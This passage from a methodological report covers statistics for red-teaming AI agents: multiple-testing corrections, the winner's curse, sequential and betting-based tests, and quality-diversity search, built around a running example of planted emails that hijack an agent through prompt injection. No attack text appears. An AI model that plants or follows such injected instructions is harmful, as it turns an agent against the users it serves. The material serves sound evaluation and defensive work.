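The rule of four failures in 20 suited a population whose two failure rates were known. Usually the rates are unknown, so the red team has to start from a criterion, such as listing emails with p above 0.1. For each email, the null hypothesis is that p is at most 0.1, and the p-value is the chance of seeing at least as many failures as observed if p were exactly 0.1. (The "p" in "p-value" is not the failure probability p.) Three failures in four give a p-value of 0.0037. For a single email, that looks like strong evidence that p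 is above 0.1, but a large batch will contain several such results by chance, as the example of the 800 emails showed.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted error rate α by the number of tests. With m tests, each at level α/m, the chance of at least one false flag is at most m · α/m = α, whether or not the tests are independent. For 1,000 emails and α = 0.05, each p-value must be at most 0.00005. The most extreme result possible in four rollouts is four failures, which has a p-value of 0.1⁴ = 0.0001. So a team that runs each of 1,000 emails four times and applies Bonferroni can't flag any of them, even if some hijack the agent every time. Five failures in five rollouts would be enough, with a p-value of 0.00001, but an email that hijacks the agent half the time would produce that result only 3% of the time.

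Bonferroni is strict because it guards against any false flag at all. A red team with 50 findings can usually live with two or three bad ones. The *false discovery proportion* is the number of false flags divided by the number of flags (or zero if there are none), and the *false discovery rate* is its expected value. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure*, from 1995, keeps this rate below a chosen level q:

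1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the j-th smallest with j · q/m.
3. Find the largest j that passes.
4. Flag the j inputs with the smallest p-values, including any that failed their own comparison along the way.

If the team flags every input with a p-value of at most t, it should expect no more than about m · t false flags. If that cut-off flags j inputs, the share of false flags is at most about m · t/j. The procedure uses the largest cut-off that keeps this bound at or below q.

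For the 1,000 emails with four rollouts each, about three of the 50 dangerous ones fail all four times. A cut-off of 0.0001 allows 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1 false flags, or about 3% of three, so Benjamini–Hochberg flags those emails at q = 0.05. This requires at least two such emails, which has an 83% chance of happening. Lowering the requirement to three failures flags about 16 emails but allows for 3.7 false ones, or 23%, which exceeds the 5% limit. Benjamini–Hochberg therefore finds about three dangerous emails where Bonferroni finds none. Three is still few for 4,000 rollouts, but the correction isn't the cause. Four rollouts per email provide too little evidence to distinguish p = 0.5 from p = 0.1 across 1,000 emails.

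Screening makes the corrections much easier to satisfy. The second stage uses only new rollouts, so the team has to correct for 121 tests rather than 1,000. With 20 rollouts per email, Bonferroni requires nine failures and keeps about 35 of the 47 dangerous emails on the list. Benjamini–Hochberg requires six and keeps about 46.

The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds on average over many repetitions of the whole exercise, so the share of false discoveries in any particular list can exceed q. The guarantee also assumes that the p-values are independent, or dependent only in certain ways.

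### When the search writes its own list

Both corrections start from a fixed list of m hypotheses. An attacker who writes each email after seeing the effect of the last one has no such list, which causes several problems.

The count m includes every input tested, even those later dropped. If a red team tests 1,000 emails, drops 990 and reports ten, m is 1,000. Any of the dropped emails could also have produced a lucky result, so leaving them out makes the correction too small.

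A red team can also take its hypothesis from the data. It might look over the failures it has found, notice that several of the emails mention the CEO, and conclude that mentioning the CEO makes an injection work. The same failures can't serve as evidence for that claim, because the team would have noticed some pattern in almost any set of failures. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, distinguish "failure cases" from "failure modes" for this reason. A failure case is one instance, and a failure mode is a rule that predicts how the model will behave on untried inputs.

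The Google DeepMind team measured how often automated searches report false failure modes. It tested several existing methods in which one language model probes another model and records what it finds, including an adaptive red-teaming method and an "investigator agent" that keeps a research log. None of these methods includes a statistical test. The tasks were mostly harmless, such as finding dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English, or prompts for which an image generator draws too many right-handed people. The team then tried to replicate each reported pattern with 100 new queries, and estimated false discovery rates of roughly 0.4 to 0.95, depending on the method.

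Those figures are estimates, because nobody has a complete list of any model's true behaviours. The tasks are also quite different from prompt injection, where a failure is often obvious. Even so, two in five reported patterns are false at the low end of the range, and almost all are false at the high end.

Madras and colleagues first tried a remedy based on screening and confirming. The searching model used half of the query budget to propose patterns, and the other half went to new queries that tested them. They then applied a variant of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure that uses e-values, a measure of evidence that allows for any dependence between tests. This brought false discovery rates down to around the target of 0.1, but it also lost 36% of the true discoveries on average for the same total budget.

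Part of that loss comes from having to declare the number of hypotheses in advance. A team that allows for 1,000 and ends up testing 200 has made its standard of evidence five times as strict as necessary. DISCO, the method Madras and colleagues propose, uses the number actually tested. In exchange, it limits the information the search can use to decide what to test next to a coarse label for how much evidence each hypothesis has, which excludes the model's outputs. The search must also stop testing a hypothesis once the evidence is strong or a fixed number of rounds has passed. These restrictions keep the number of hypotheses tested from depending too much on chance results in individual tests. DISCO made more true discoveries than comparable methods with the same guarantee.

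A simpler method is a *holdout*, in which the tester sets aside part of the data before the search begins and uses it only for testing. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) uses a holdout to compare a model before and after modification. For each group of related prompts, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes one difference between the two versions. A second language model then scores how well answers to held-out prompts fit that description, without being told which version wrote them. The method keeps the differences that are significant after Benjamini–Hochberg correction at q = 0.05.

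For a model given extensive extra training on reasoning, an average of 108 out of 135 proposed differences survived on one set of prompts. After a narrower edit to a model's stored knowledge, 41 out of 135 did. So even a careful reader of 20 pairs often proposed differences that did not hold up or were too small to detect.

Pope and colleagues also split their data by prompt, keeping all answers to one prompt in the same part of the split. Red teams need the same precaution. If the search finds an injection that works and the holdout contains a light rewording of it, testing on the holdout will confirm that the injection works but give little evidence about whether the pattern extends to other injections.

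### Estimating the failure rate of a selected input

An email that passes a test probably has a p above the threshold. The red team will usually also want to report how far above, but the rollouts that got the email onto the list are the wrong ones for estimating that.

The cleanest solution is to use the first rollouts only to select inputs and to estimate p from the new rollouts alone. In the screening example, a low-risk email that reached the second stage had an observed failure rate of at least 25% in its first four rollouts. Its 20 new rollouts give 2% on average, which is the true rate. Pooling all 24 rollouts gives about 6%, three times the true rate, because the pool includes the failure that got the email flagged.

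New rollouts must be real runs of the agent. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows what happens when a model's predictions are used instead. It studies policy decisions, such as which city should receive which refugees. Researchers in this field often fit a model to past outcomes, use it to choose the best assignments, and then use a model to predict how much those assignments would help. Many split the data in two and fit a separate model for the evaluation, believing that this removes the winner's curse.

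To test that belief, Bastani and colleagues built a simulated refugee programme in which no assignment could beat a random one. The standard method still produced estimated employment gains of around 60%. Splitting the data removes random errors specific to one half, but two models of the same kind can share systematic errors, and the optimizer selects cases where those errors are favourable. A red team would have the same problem if it used one low-compute predictor to choose emails and another to confirm them, or if the same faulty judge scored both stages.

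*Shrinkage*, the pull toward the average that hierarchical models apply, corrects selected estimates without new data. If the assumed distribution of p is right, the estimate for an email depends only on its own record, even if the team picked that record out of a thousand. In the screening population, emails that fail once in four rollouts have an observed failure rate of 25% but an average p of 9%, and only 15% of them are dangerous. Among emails that fail twice, the average p is 45% and 90% are dangerous. The population was known exactly here, but an adaptive search keeps changing it, so shrinkage can pull the estimates for its best emails down too far.

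*Selection-aware inference* includes the selection rule in the calculation. Suppose the team only looks at emails that failed at least once in four rollouts. Every email on the list has at least one failure, so a single failure is no evidence of a high p. The value of p that best explains one failure, given that the email is on the list, is 0 rather than 25%. For two failures it is about 46% rather than 50%, and for three it barely changes. Bastani and colleagues note that such corrections make better use of the data than splitting does, but that each one has to be tailored to a particular selection method. That is manageable for "at least one failure in four", but it would be very hard for an attacker model that reads transcripts and rewrites its emails accordingly.

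When the sample budget allows, fresh rollouts are the best choice because they require no theory of how the search selected inputs. Otherwise, shrinkage is a reasonable fallback.

### Comparing searches of different sizes

The winner's curse also distorts comparisons, since the side with more candidates gets more chances at a lucky result. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies this in benchmarking, where developers often use a set of questions to search for the best prompt and then report the winning prompt's score on those same questions. The same arithmetic applies to red-teaming, with emails in place of prompts and rollouts in place of questions, although a high score there is bad rather than good.

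In one simulation, every prompt had the same true accuracy, about 59.6%, and was tested on 500 questions. On average, the best score among three prompts was 1.5 percentage points above the true accuracy. The gap was 3.1 points with ten prompts and 4.0 points with 50. When three prompts were tried on each of two equally good systems, the first system had the higher best score 48% of the time. When 50 prompts were tried on the first and three on the second, that rose to 94%. For the same reason, a red team that searches harder for failures in agent A than in agent B should expect A to look less safe, even if the two are equally safe.

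Error bars don't help if the estimate they surround is biased. In a similar simulation, the usual 95% interval around the best of 50 prompts contained the true accuracy only 49.3% of the time. Every interval that missed was too high, even though the intervals were wider than they needed to be.

Zhang and colleagues propose a reporting method called SIREN. After the search, the developer freezes a shortlist of candidates and takes a pool of questions that the search never used. SIREN randomly splits the pool in half, ten times in the main experiments. Each time, it uses the scores on one half to set each candidate's weight, then applies those weights to the scores on the other half. It averages the results over the splits and computes an interval that accounts for uncertainty about which candidate is best. In the simulations with identical prompts, its average error stayed below 0.4 points,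 and its intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time.

The researchers then ran two prompt-search methods on 11 open-weight models, with four budgets and two subjects (mathematics and law) from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test, for a total of 176 cases. Averaged by subject and search method, the winning prompt's score was between 1.0 and 3.1 points above the reference value, while SIREN was within 0.2 points of it. The winning score correctly indicated whether tuning had beaten the default prompt in 109 of the 176 cases, and SIREN did in 167.

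These real-model results are weaker evidence than they look, because the reference value is the performance of SIREN's own weighting rule. With the settings in these experiments, a prompt that scores five points higher than another gets only about 5% more weight. The rule therefore comes close to picking a prompt from the shortlist at random, and the best prompt on a shortlist really is better than a random one. Zhang and colleagues address this in a further analysis by comparing each method with its own target. The winning score was then off by 0.22 points on average and SIREN by 0.24, and each was right about tuning in 165 cases.

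The simulations show the curse clearly, but the prompt-tuning experiments show very little of it. That shouldn't reassure a red team, whose measurements can be much noisier. A score on 500 questions has a standard error of about two percentage points, while the measured failure rate of an email with a true failure rate of 10% has a standard error of 15 points after four rollouts.

### Counting real discoveries without naming them

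Sometimes it is enough to know how many of the flagged emails are dangerous, without knowing which. This is easier, and statisticians have a standard tool for it, *Storey's estimator*. When a null hypothesis is true, its p-value is at or above any chosen cut-off λ at least a share 1 − λ of the time. The number of true null hypotheses is therefore, on average, at most

(number of p-values at or above λ)/(1 − λ).

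In the screening example, the 121 emails each had 20 new rollouts, and the null hypothesis is again that p is at most 0.1. With λ = 0.05, about 74 emails have p-values at or above λ, and 74/0.95 is about 78. So at most about 78 emails meet the null hypothesis, and at least about 43 have p above 0.1. The true number is 47. The limit depends heavily on λ, and at λ = 0.5 it is about 146, which is no help with 121 emails. The tester has to fix λ before seeing the data, because choosing it afterwards is another way to search for a favourable result.

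Storey's estimator needs a fixed set of tests that all end at a planned time. Cho, Lindon and Kallus (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth*, remove both requirements. They define an agent's quality as the number or share of its decisions that were correct, in settings where nobody ever learns for certain which ones were. Their method uses e-values to build two running measures of evidence for each decision, one for it and one against it, and computes upper and lower bounds on quality from them. The bounds are valid on average even if each decision depends on earlier results and the tester chooses when to stop based on the data. They also prove that, given one e-value per decision, their approach can always do at least as well as Storey's estimator on the same evidence.

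An adaptive agent is difficult to analyze because its decisions depend on earlier results. Cho and colleagues give an example in which an agent makes a good change, gets a false alarm about it, and responds with a "fix" that is bad. Noise in the first test has therefore affected whether the second change is actually good. In this example, a plausible way of building a 90% confidence set misses the right answer 14.5% of the time, although it would be fine if the truth were fixed in advance. An attacker that drops a good email after an unlucky run and builds on a worse one faces much the same problem.

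Their case study concerns programming rather than red-teaming. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each proposed up to 50 changes to speed up NetworkX, an open-source Python library, and each change was timed on up to 150 generated graphs. The estimated lower bound on the share of changes that made the code at least 5% faster was about 15% for Opus, while the upper bound for Haiku was 11%. Each agent ran only once, and the comparison is presented as an illustration, not a rigorous evaluation of the two models. A red team could apply the same method to an automated attacker's claims and report what share of its "successful" emails are above a stated threshold before testing any single email enough to be sure of it.

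### Whether a real failure can be a false discovery

A security engineer may object that if the agent sent the resignation letter, the vulnerability is real, whatever a correction for multiple testing shows. An attacker needs only one success, so the false discovery rate doesn't matter to them.

This is right as a claim that failures exist, provided the judge was right. All 74 falsely flagged emails in the screening example did hijack the agent. Low-risk emails also matter as a group. If each of the 1,000 emails goes out once, the 50 dangerous ones cause 25 failures on average and the 950 low-risk ones cause 19. A developer who fixed only the confirmed list would leave more than 40% of the expected failures in place. If the harm is severe enough, the right criterion may be whether an email can cause any failure.

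But red teams seldom claim only that a failure exists. They also say that one email is worse than another, that a certain kind of wording works, that an attack succeeds 75% of the time, or that the new version of the agent is safer. Each of these claims can be false even though every failure behind it happened. If a red team picks the three worst results from 800 identical emails, the failures are real but the ranking is false. Madras and colleagues make the same argument about patterns, which they consider more useful to developers than single examples.

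A red team can satisfy both sides by keeping two records. One is a log of every failure it has seen, ordered by severity, with no statistical test for entry. The other is a shorter list of inputs and patterns with their failure rates, each of which should be added only after new rollouts.

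## Tests that allow sampling to stop early

The calculations so far fixed the number of rollouts in advance, which is often wasteful. If an email hijacks the agent in each of its first six runs, there is little need for 94 more. A tester will want to stop once the answer looks clear, but an ordinary test loses its error guarantee if the stopping point depends on the results.

### Why repeated checks break an ordinary test

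Suppose a red team flags emails with p above 0.1, and one email has p = 0.1 exactly. If the team runs it 20 times and tests once at the end, it needs five failures for a p-value below 0.05, which happens 4.3% of the time. If the team instead computes the p-value after every rollout and stops as soon as it drops below 0.05, two failures in the first three rollouts are enough, and so are three in the first eight. The chance of a false flag within 20 rollouts rises to 9.1%, and it keeps rising with more rollouts. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a tester who never stops checking is certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually.

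More checks can inflate the false positive rate much further. Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, simulated 10,000 comparisons of two equally good systems, checked an ordinary 95% interval after each batch of data, and stopped if it favoured the first system. The first system was wrongly favoured in 16.38% of the simulations, compared with 2.5% for a single planned check.

### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

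Abraham Wald published a solution in 1945. The tester names a low failure rate p0 and a high one p1, and after each rollout computes how much better p1 explains the record than p0 does. After x failures in n rollouts, this likelihood ratio is

Λ = (p1/p0)^x · ((1 − p1)/(1 − p0))^(n − x).

Let α be the permitted chance of accepting the high rate, p1, when the low rate, p0, is true, and let β be the permitted chance of accepting p0 when p1 is true. The tester accepts p1 once Λ reaches (1 − β)/α, accepts p0 once Λ falls to β/(1 − α), and otherwise runs the agent again.

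Take p0 = 0.02, p1 = 0.2 and 5% for both errors. The limits are 19 and 1/19. Each failure multiplies Λ by 10 and each clean rollout multiplies it by 0.8/0.98, or about 0.82. Fifteen clean rollouts bring Λ down to 0.048, just below 1/19, so the tester accepts the low rate. Two failures and eight clean rollouts give 19.7, so two failures within the first ten are enough to accept the high rate. Each further failure buys the email about 12 more rollouts:

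| Failures so far | Accept p = 0.2 if they came within | Accept p = 0.02 at |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 15 rollouts |
| 1 | – | 27 rollouts |
| 2 | 10 rollouts | 40 rollouts |
| 3 | 22 rollouts | 52 rollouts |
| 4 | 34 rollouts | 64 rollouts |

The real error rates are slightly lower than the test was designed for, because Λ usually jumps past its limit. An email with p = 0.02 gets the wrong verdict 2.3% of the time, and one with p = 0.2 gets it 4.7% of the time. The smallest fixed-size test that keeps both errors under 5% takes 30 rollouts and accepts the high rate if three or more fail. Wald's test takes 19 rollouts on average if p = 0.02 and 12 if p = 0.2. Wald and Wolfowitz showed that no test with the same error rates has a lower average at either value. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) uses this result as its benchmark.

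Emails outside the range from 0.02 to 0.2 are even cheaper. One with p = 0.5 takes about four rollouts.

Results are harder to interpret for emails with failure rates between p0 and p1. At p = 0.08, failures raise Λ about as fast as clean rollouts lower it, so Λ has no strong trend toward either threshold. The test takes about 25 rollouts on average, sometimes far more, and accepts the low rate 56% of the time and the high rate 44% of the time. Neither result is exactly an error, since the true rate is neither p0 nor p1, but a developer who reads "accept p = 0.02" as "this email is nearly harmless" will be wrong about many emails with p = 0.08. The tester should choose p0 and p1 so that either result is tolerable for any rate between them, and should set a maximum number of rollouts, after which the result is "undecided".

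*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) builds that third verdict into a tool that checks whether an agent has got worse after an update. A fixed-size test for a ten-point drop needs about 100 runs per scenario, so a suite of 50 scenarios needs 5,000 runs. At $5 to $15 per run, the suite costs $25,000 to $75,000. Bhardwaj expected Wald's test to halve the number of runs, and reports that it cut them by 78% in experiments with three scenarios and five models. A cut that large is plausible when an agent's true rate lies well outside the range between p0 and p1, but a team looking for small changes shouldn't budget for it.

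The failure rate observed when a test stops early is also a poor estimate of p. For emails with p = 0.2, the test ends at the second failure 62% of the time, and the observed failure rate at that point averages 40%. This is another form of the winner's curse, and the remedy is again to estimate p from fresh rollouts.

### Testing by betting

Wald's test requires specifying two rates, but a red team often has only a threshold, p0, and wants to know whether p is above it. *Anytime-valid tests* can answer this without a specific alternative rate, and they are easiest to understand as a series of bets.

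Start with a wealth of 1. Before each rollout, choose a bet λ between 0 and 1/p0, using anything learned so far. Let X be 1 if the rollout is a failure and 0 if it is clean. After the rollout, multiply the wealth by

1 + λ(X − p0).

With p0 = 0.1 and λ = 2, a failure multiplies the wealth by 2.8 and a clean rollout multiplies it by 0.8. If p is exactly 0.1, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the wealth stays the same on average. If p is lower, the wealth shrinks on average. No choice of bets can make it grow on average in either case, because each bet is placed before its result is known.

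The wealth can still grow by luck, but if p is at most p0, the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. This is *Ville's inequality*. To see why it holds, imagine a gambler who starts with 1 and stops on reaching 20. If the gambler reached 20 more than 5% of the time, their average final wealth would be above 20 × 0.05 = 1, which is impossible in a game that is fair or worse. So a tester who flags an email when its wealth reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of a false flag, however often they look and whatever makes them stop.

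Statisticians call a non-negative quantity an *e-value* if its average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. The wealth is an e-value no matter when the tester stops. If λ is constant, the wealth is also a likelihood ratio. With λ = 2 and p0 = 0.1, it equals Wald's ratio for 0.28 against 0.1, but the betting test has no lower limit at which the tester gives up.

The bet size λ affects how quickly the test flags an email but not the test's validity. With λ = 2, three straight failures bring the wealth to 22, and an email with p = 0.5 takes between eight and nine rollouts on average to be flagged. With λ = 4, two straight failures are enough. But each clean rollout then reduces the wealth by 40%, so for an email with p = 0.2 the wealth shrinks in the long run and the test may never flag it, even though its failure rate is twice the threshold. In *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential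 Decisions on Language Model Updates*, Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026) avoid guessing the right bet by averaging the wealth over a range of bet sizes. This average grows nearly as fast as the wealth from the best bet size in hindsight. As a rule of thumb, they say the test needs about ln(1/α)/g rollouts, where g is the average growth in the logarithm of the wealth per rollout.

Betting also gives an interval for p that is updated after each sample. The tester plays a separate game against every candidate value m and keeps the values for which the wealth has not yet reached 1/α. These intervals form a *confidence sequence*. With probability at least 1 − α, every interval in the sequence contains the true value. Hsu and Shekhar (2026) build one this way in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* to track a new model's score on a fixed set of questions.

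### What early stopping costs

Allowing sampling to stop at any time loosens the upper bound on p. After 25 clean rollouts, the fixed-size bound is 11%, while a confidence sequence that averages over all the allowed bets gives 16%. After 100 clean rollouts, the two bounds are 3% and 4.4%.

Allowing early stopping also reduces power. Suppose the red team has at most 13 rollouts to test whether an email's p is above 0.1, and its true value is 0.5. A fixed-size test that uses all 13 flags the email 95% of the time. The betting test with λ = 2 flags it 88% of the time but uses about eight rollouts on average.

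When the difference between two systems is small, an anytime-valid test can need many more samples than a fixed-size test. Hait simulated two systems whose true scores differ by 7.3 points across four groups of questions. A fixed-size test needs 176 paired questions for a 50% chance of detecting the gap and 403 for an 80% chance. The anytime-valid test needed a median of 765 or 965, depending on how it sampled the groups. Half the simulations had finished by the median, so the fairer comparison is with the 176 questions needed for a 50% chance, although the fixed-size test also had the advantage of knowing the variances. Keeping a separate valid interval for each group raised the median to about 4,520. A red team should therefore decide before it starts whether it needs a valid interval for every type of attack or only for the total.

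Part of this overhead comes from allowing sampling to continue indefinitely, an option red teams rarely use. If the tester can set a maximum number of rollouts, a test can use its whole error allowance within that limit.

### Savings in robot and agent evaluations

Snyder and colleagues used this principle to design STEP, a test for deciding which of two robot controllers completes a task more often. Before any trial, the tester sets a maximum number of trials per controller and a false-alarm rate. STEP spreads the false-alarm rate evenly over the planned trials, then calculates whether the evidence is strong enough to stop for every possible pair of success counts at every stage. In simulations with 45 pairs of true success rates, STEP kept its false-alarm rate at the chosen 5%. Barnard's test, a standard method for a fixed number of trials, did not stay at 5% when the researchers re-ran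 it after every trial.

They also tried STEP on real robots and in a simulator:

| Comparison | Observed success rates | Trials available per side | STEP stopped at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 |
| Cleaning a spill | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate | 68% and 76% | 100 | no decision |
| Putting a spoon on a towel (simulated) | 8% and 39% | 500 | 36 |
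| Putting an eggplant in a basket (simulated) | 40% and 56% | 500 | 131 |
| Stacking cubes (simulated) | 0% and 3% | 500 | 225 |

The three simulated tasks took 392 trials per controller in total, compared with 554 and 578 for two other sequential tests and 1,500 for running every trial. Nearly all the savings over the 578-trial test came from the cube-stacking task, where successes were very rare. That is encouraging for red teams, because the failures they look for are often rare too. However, each stopping point comes from a single sequence of results, and a different order of the same trials could have changed it.

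Early stopping saves the most trials when the gap between controllers is large. Snyder and colleagues estimate that confirming an eight-point gap like the one in the carrot comparison would take about 500 trials per controller, ten times the usual number in robotics papers.

*GateAudit* (Panda, 2026) reports larger savings for software agents. Its method picks the best of several agents on a fixed set of tasks, with at most a 5% chance of picking the wrong one. It needed 54% to 87% fewer complete runs than testing every agent on every task. In 500 simulated contests decided by a single task, the error rates of its variants and a related method ranged from 0.2% to 4.6%.

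But much of the saving comes from runs that finish early rather than from statistics. In the replays of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, every agent first runs for 40 steps, and any run that has ended by then already has its final score. With four agents, simply completing the unfinished runs takes 46.3% of the total, compared with 46.1% for GateAudit. The sequential test contributed more on HumanEval+, a set of short coding problems, where it cut the share from 32.5% to 13.4% with 12 agents. In Panda's five live evaluations, it never eliminated an agent.

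### Moving rollouts toward uncertain inputs

A tester who looks at results as they arrive can also choose what to run next. *Bandit* methods divide trials among options whose rewards are unknown. The *upper confidence bound* rule scores each email by its estimated failure rate plus a margin that shrinks as the email gets more rollouts, then runs the email with the highest score. It therefore favors emails on which the agent fails often or that have had few rollouts. *Sequential halving* gives every email the same small number of rollouts, drops the half with the fewest failures, and repeats with the rest.

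These methods are good at finding bad inputs, but a fixed budget doesn't guarantee a limit on their error rate. Panda gave sequential halving and an upper-confidence-bound method about as many runs as GateAudit used, or fewer. On MBPP+, another coding benchmark, with 12 agents, sequential halving chose the wrong winner 54.5% of the time and the upper-confidence-bound method 47.5%. Their error rates on the other benchmarks were at most 10.5%, so the risk of error depends on how closely matched the agents are.

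Adaptive allocation also biases simple averages. In the invented population from earlier, 10% of emails have p = 0.55 and the rest have p = 0.05, so the true average is 10%. Suppose each email gets one rollout, and ten more if that rollout is a failure. Dividing all failures by all rollouts gives about 21%, roughly twice the true average, because the emails with p = 0.55 get most of the extra rollouts. Averaging the emails' own failure rates gives about 4%, less than half the true average, because an email with no failure on its first rollout is recorded at zero, while a first failure is averaged with ten more rollouts. Even an email with p = 0.55 has a 45% chance of being recorded at zero.

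The standard correction weights each result by the inverse of its chance of selection. If the tester picks an email with probability π and its share of the target population is q, the result is multiplied by q/π. Hait shows that this keeps the estimate unbiased even when π changes after every result, as long as π is known and never zero for an email that matters. Dropping an email outright sets its π to zero, so the tester should leave every email a small chance of another run.

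If an email has a hundredth of its normal chance of selection, one surprising result from it counts a hundred times as much, so every bet has to be small enough to withstand that result, even if it never occurs. This is why Neyman allocation, which minimises the variance of a fixed-size estimate, can slow a sequential test. Zhou, Xie and Liu study it when a language model predicts each outcome and people check some of the predictions. As the model's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%, Neyman allocation needed more human checks, because it almost never checked the confident predictions. Their own method makes each item's chance of being checked at least proportional to how wrong its prediction could be, and it needed fewer checks than every alternative they tried.

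Uniform random sampling is hard to beat by much. Hsu and Shekhar compared several adaptive rules on synthetic test sets and found that none was best overall and that uniform sampling was often competitive. In Hait's replay of real language-model scores, an adaptive rule saved about 6% over uniform sampling for two of three target populations. For the third, it saved 27.5%, but simply sampling in proportion to the target population saved 23%.

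### Correlated rollouts

Betting tests don't require independent rollouts, but they do require the chance of failure on the next rollout to be at most p0, whatever happened on earlier ones. Conditions shared across rollouts can violate this requirement. Suppose a search tool is slow on half of all days, and p is 0.2 on those days and 0 on the others. The average is 0.1, so the claim "p is at most 0.1 on average" is true. But if the tester does all the rollouts on one day and that day is slow, the test with λ = 2 will eventually flag the email. The false-alarm rate for the claim about the average is therefore close to 50%, not 5%.

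Repeated inputs have the same effect. In the towel experiment, Snyder and colleagues used five starting arrangements ten times each. The 19 trials support a conclusion about those five arrangements. They give much weaker evidence about new arrangements, because the effective sample size for those is closer to five than to 50.

One solution is to treat the whole dependent block as a single unit. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) does this for the steps inside one agent run, where each step depends on the earlier ones. The method uses complete past runs to estimate how a checker's scores develop in successful and unsuccessful runs. It then computes a likelihood ratio for the entire sequence of scores so far and ends a run that will probably fail. On one dataset, the agent kept up to 90% of its original accuracy with 80% of the tokens. A red team could stop unpromising attacks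 early in a similar way, but it would first need a few hundred labelled runs, and new ones if the agent changed.

### A model that changes during testing

If a vendor updates the agent halfway through, p changes. The betting test remains valid as long as p stays at or below p0, but a flag then means only that p was above p0 at some point, and the vendor may have fixed the problem since.

A change for the worse is harder to notice. After 50 clean rollouts with λ = 2, the wealth has fallen to about 0.000014. If an update then makes the agent fail every time, the test needs 14 failures to raise the alarm, whereas a fresh test would need three. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues address this by splitting the initial wealth among many possible starting times, so that some of it has not yet been bet when the failures begin.

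An agent can behave differently even when its weights haven't changed. Panda ran the same model on the same 18 tasks, using two types of graphics processor. Rounding differences changed the outcome of five of one agent's 18 runs, which moved it from second place to first. A certificate from one type of hardware may not apply to another.

### An attacker that adapts

An attacker that rewrites its emails after every result would invalidate most of the tests in this report, but a betting test still works if its null hypothesis is that *no* email the attacker could write has p above p0. Under that hypothesis, every multiplier averages at most 1, whichever email comes next. If the wealth reaches 20, the team can conclude that at least one of the emails was above the threshold. The test doesn't identify which one, so the team still has to confirm individual emails with fresh rollouts.

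Zhou, Vossler and colleagues test a claim of this kind, that a system performs acceptably on every group making up at least 5% of its inputs. Their automated auditor learns where the system does badly and samples more from there. On science questions with artificially added weaknesses, it found the weak groups more often than fixed testing plans did, and an auditor given the weak group in advance needed only 15 to 25 observations. They also applied the method to a tool that extracts information from clinical notes, whose accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. Without access to the category labels, the auditor learned to concentrate its sampling on the worst categories.

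Passing such an audit is much weaker evidence than failing it. The weaker auditors in these experiments often passed systems that had a real weakness because they never found it. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues prove that no valid test can have more than a negligible chance of passing a system before the auditor's planned budget runs out, since an adaptive auditor might always find a weakness on its next attempt. A red team can therefore stop early when a system fails, but it almost always has to use its full budget before passing one.

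### Thousands of tests at once

With 1,000 emails, the Bonferroni correction raises the wealth each betting test must reach from 20 to 20,000. Wealth grows exponentially, so with λ = 2, an email with p = 0.5 needs about 26 rollouts to reach 20,000, roughly three times as many as it needs to reach 20. The threshold can be lower if the team only needs to limit the false discovery rate.

Most of the budget goes to harmless emails, so the team saves the most rollouts by dropping those quickly. In the earlier screening example, 50 of 1,000 emails have p = 0.5 and the other 950 have p = 0.02. The two-stage plan used 6,420 rollouts and kept 47 dangerous emails. Suppose the team instead runs Wald's test of 0.02 against 0.5 on each email, flagging it when Λ reaches 20,000 and dropping it when Λ falls below 0.07. The team then drops any email whose first four rollouts are clean. It again keeps about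 47 dangerous emails, with almost no false flags, but uses about 4,700 rollouts.

The results depend heavily on the choice of the two rates. The earlier test of 0.02 against 0.2 at 5% errors would take about 18,000 rollouts for the same 1,000 emails, because every harmless email needs at least 15 clean rollouts before the team can drop it. That test would produce around 22 false flags but catch most emails with p = 0.2. The test that uses fewer rollouts drops 41% of those emails after their first four rollouts.

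## Simulation experiments on archives that keep the best result

The tests in the previous section help a tester decide when to stop running one input. A quality-diversity search must instead decide, thousands of times, whether a new input should replace the one already in its category. If each replacement depends on a single noisy run, errors build up over the search. Most experiments on this problem use simulated robots or mathematical test functions, because researchers can then re-run every stored result hundreds of times to see which ones belong in the archive.

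### How MAP-Elites works

MAP-Elites is the most widely used algorithm of this kind. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, designed it for questions such as which robot is fastest for each combination of height and weight. The user chooses a score to maximise and a few features to vary, then divides the range of each feature into intervals. Each combination of intervals is a *cell* with room for one solution, its *elite*. The algorithm has five steps:

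1. Generate some random solutions, run each one, and put it in the cell that matches its features. If several belong in the same cell, keep the one with the highest score.
2. Pick an occupied cell at random and make a randomly altered copy of its elite.
3. Run the copy once and record its score and features.
4. Find the cell for those features. If the cell is empty or the copy scored higher than the elite, store the copy and its score. Otherwise discard the copy.
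5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out.

In red-teaming, the solution might be a planted email, the score might be its observed failure rate, and the features might be its type of attack and its tone. *Quality Diversity Algorithms*, a web page from the French computer science laboratory LORIA, lists searching for adversarial prompts against Meta's Llama 3 as one of the algorithm's recent uses.

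In one of Mouret and Clune's experiments, a small neural network looks for objects in an eight-pixel image. The network's score is the percentage it gets right of all 256 possible images, so luck doesn't affect it. When scores are noisy, the noise enters at step 3, and step 4 preserves it because each cell stores the highest score any solution has achieved there. The algorithm never reruns the elite to check that score.

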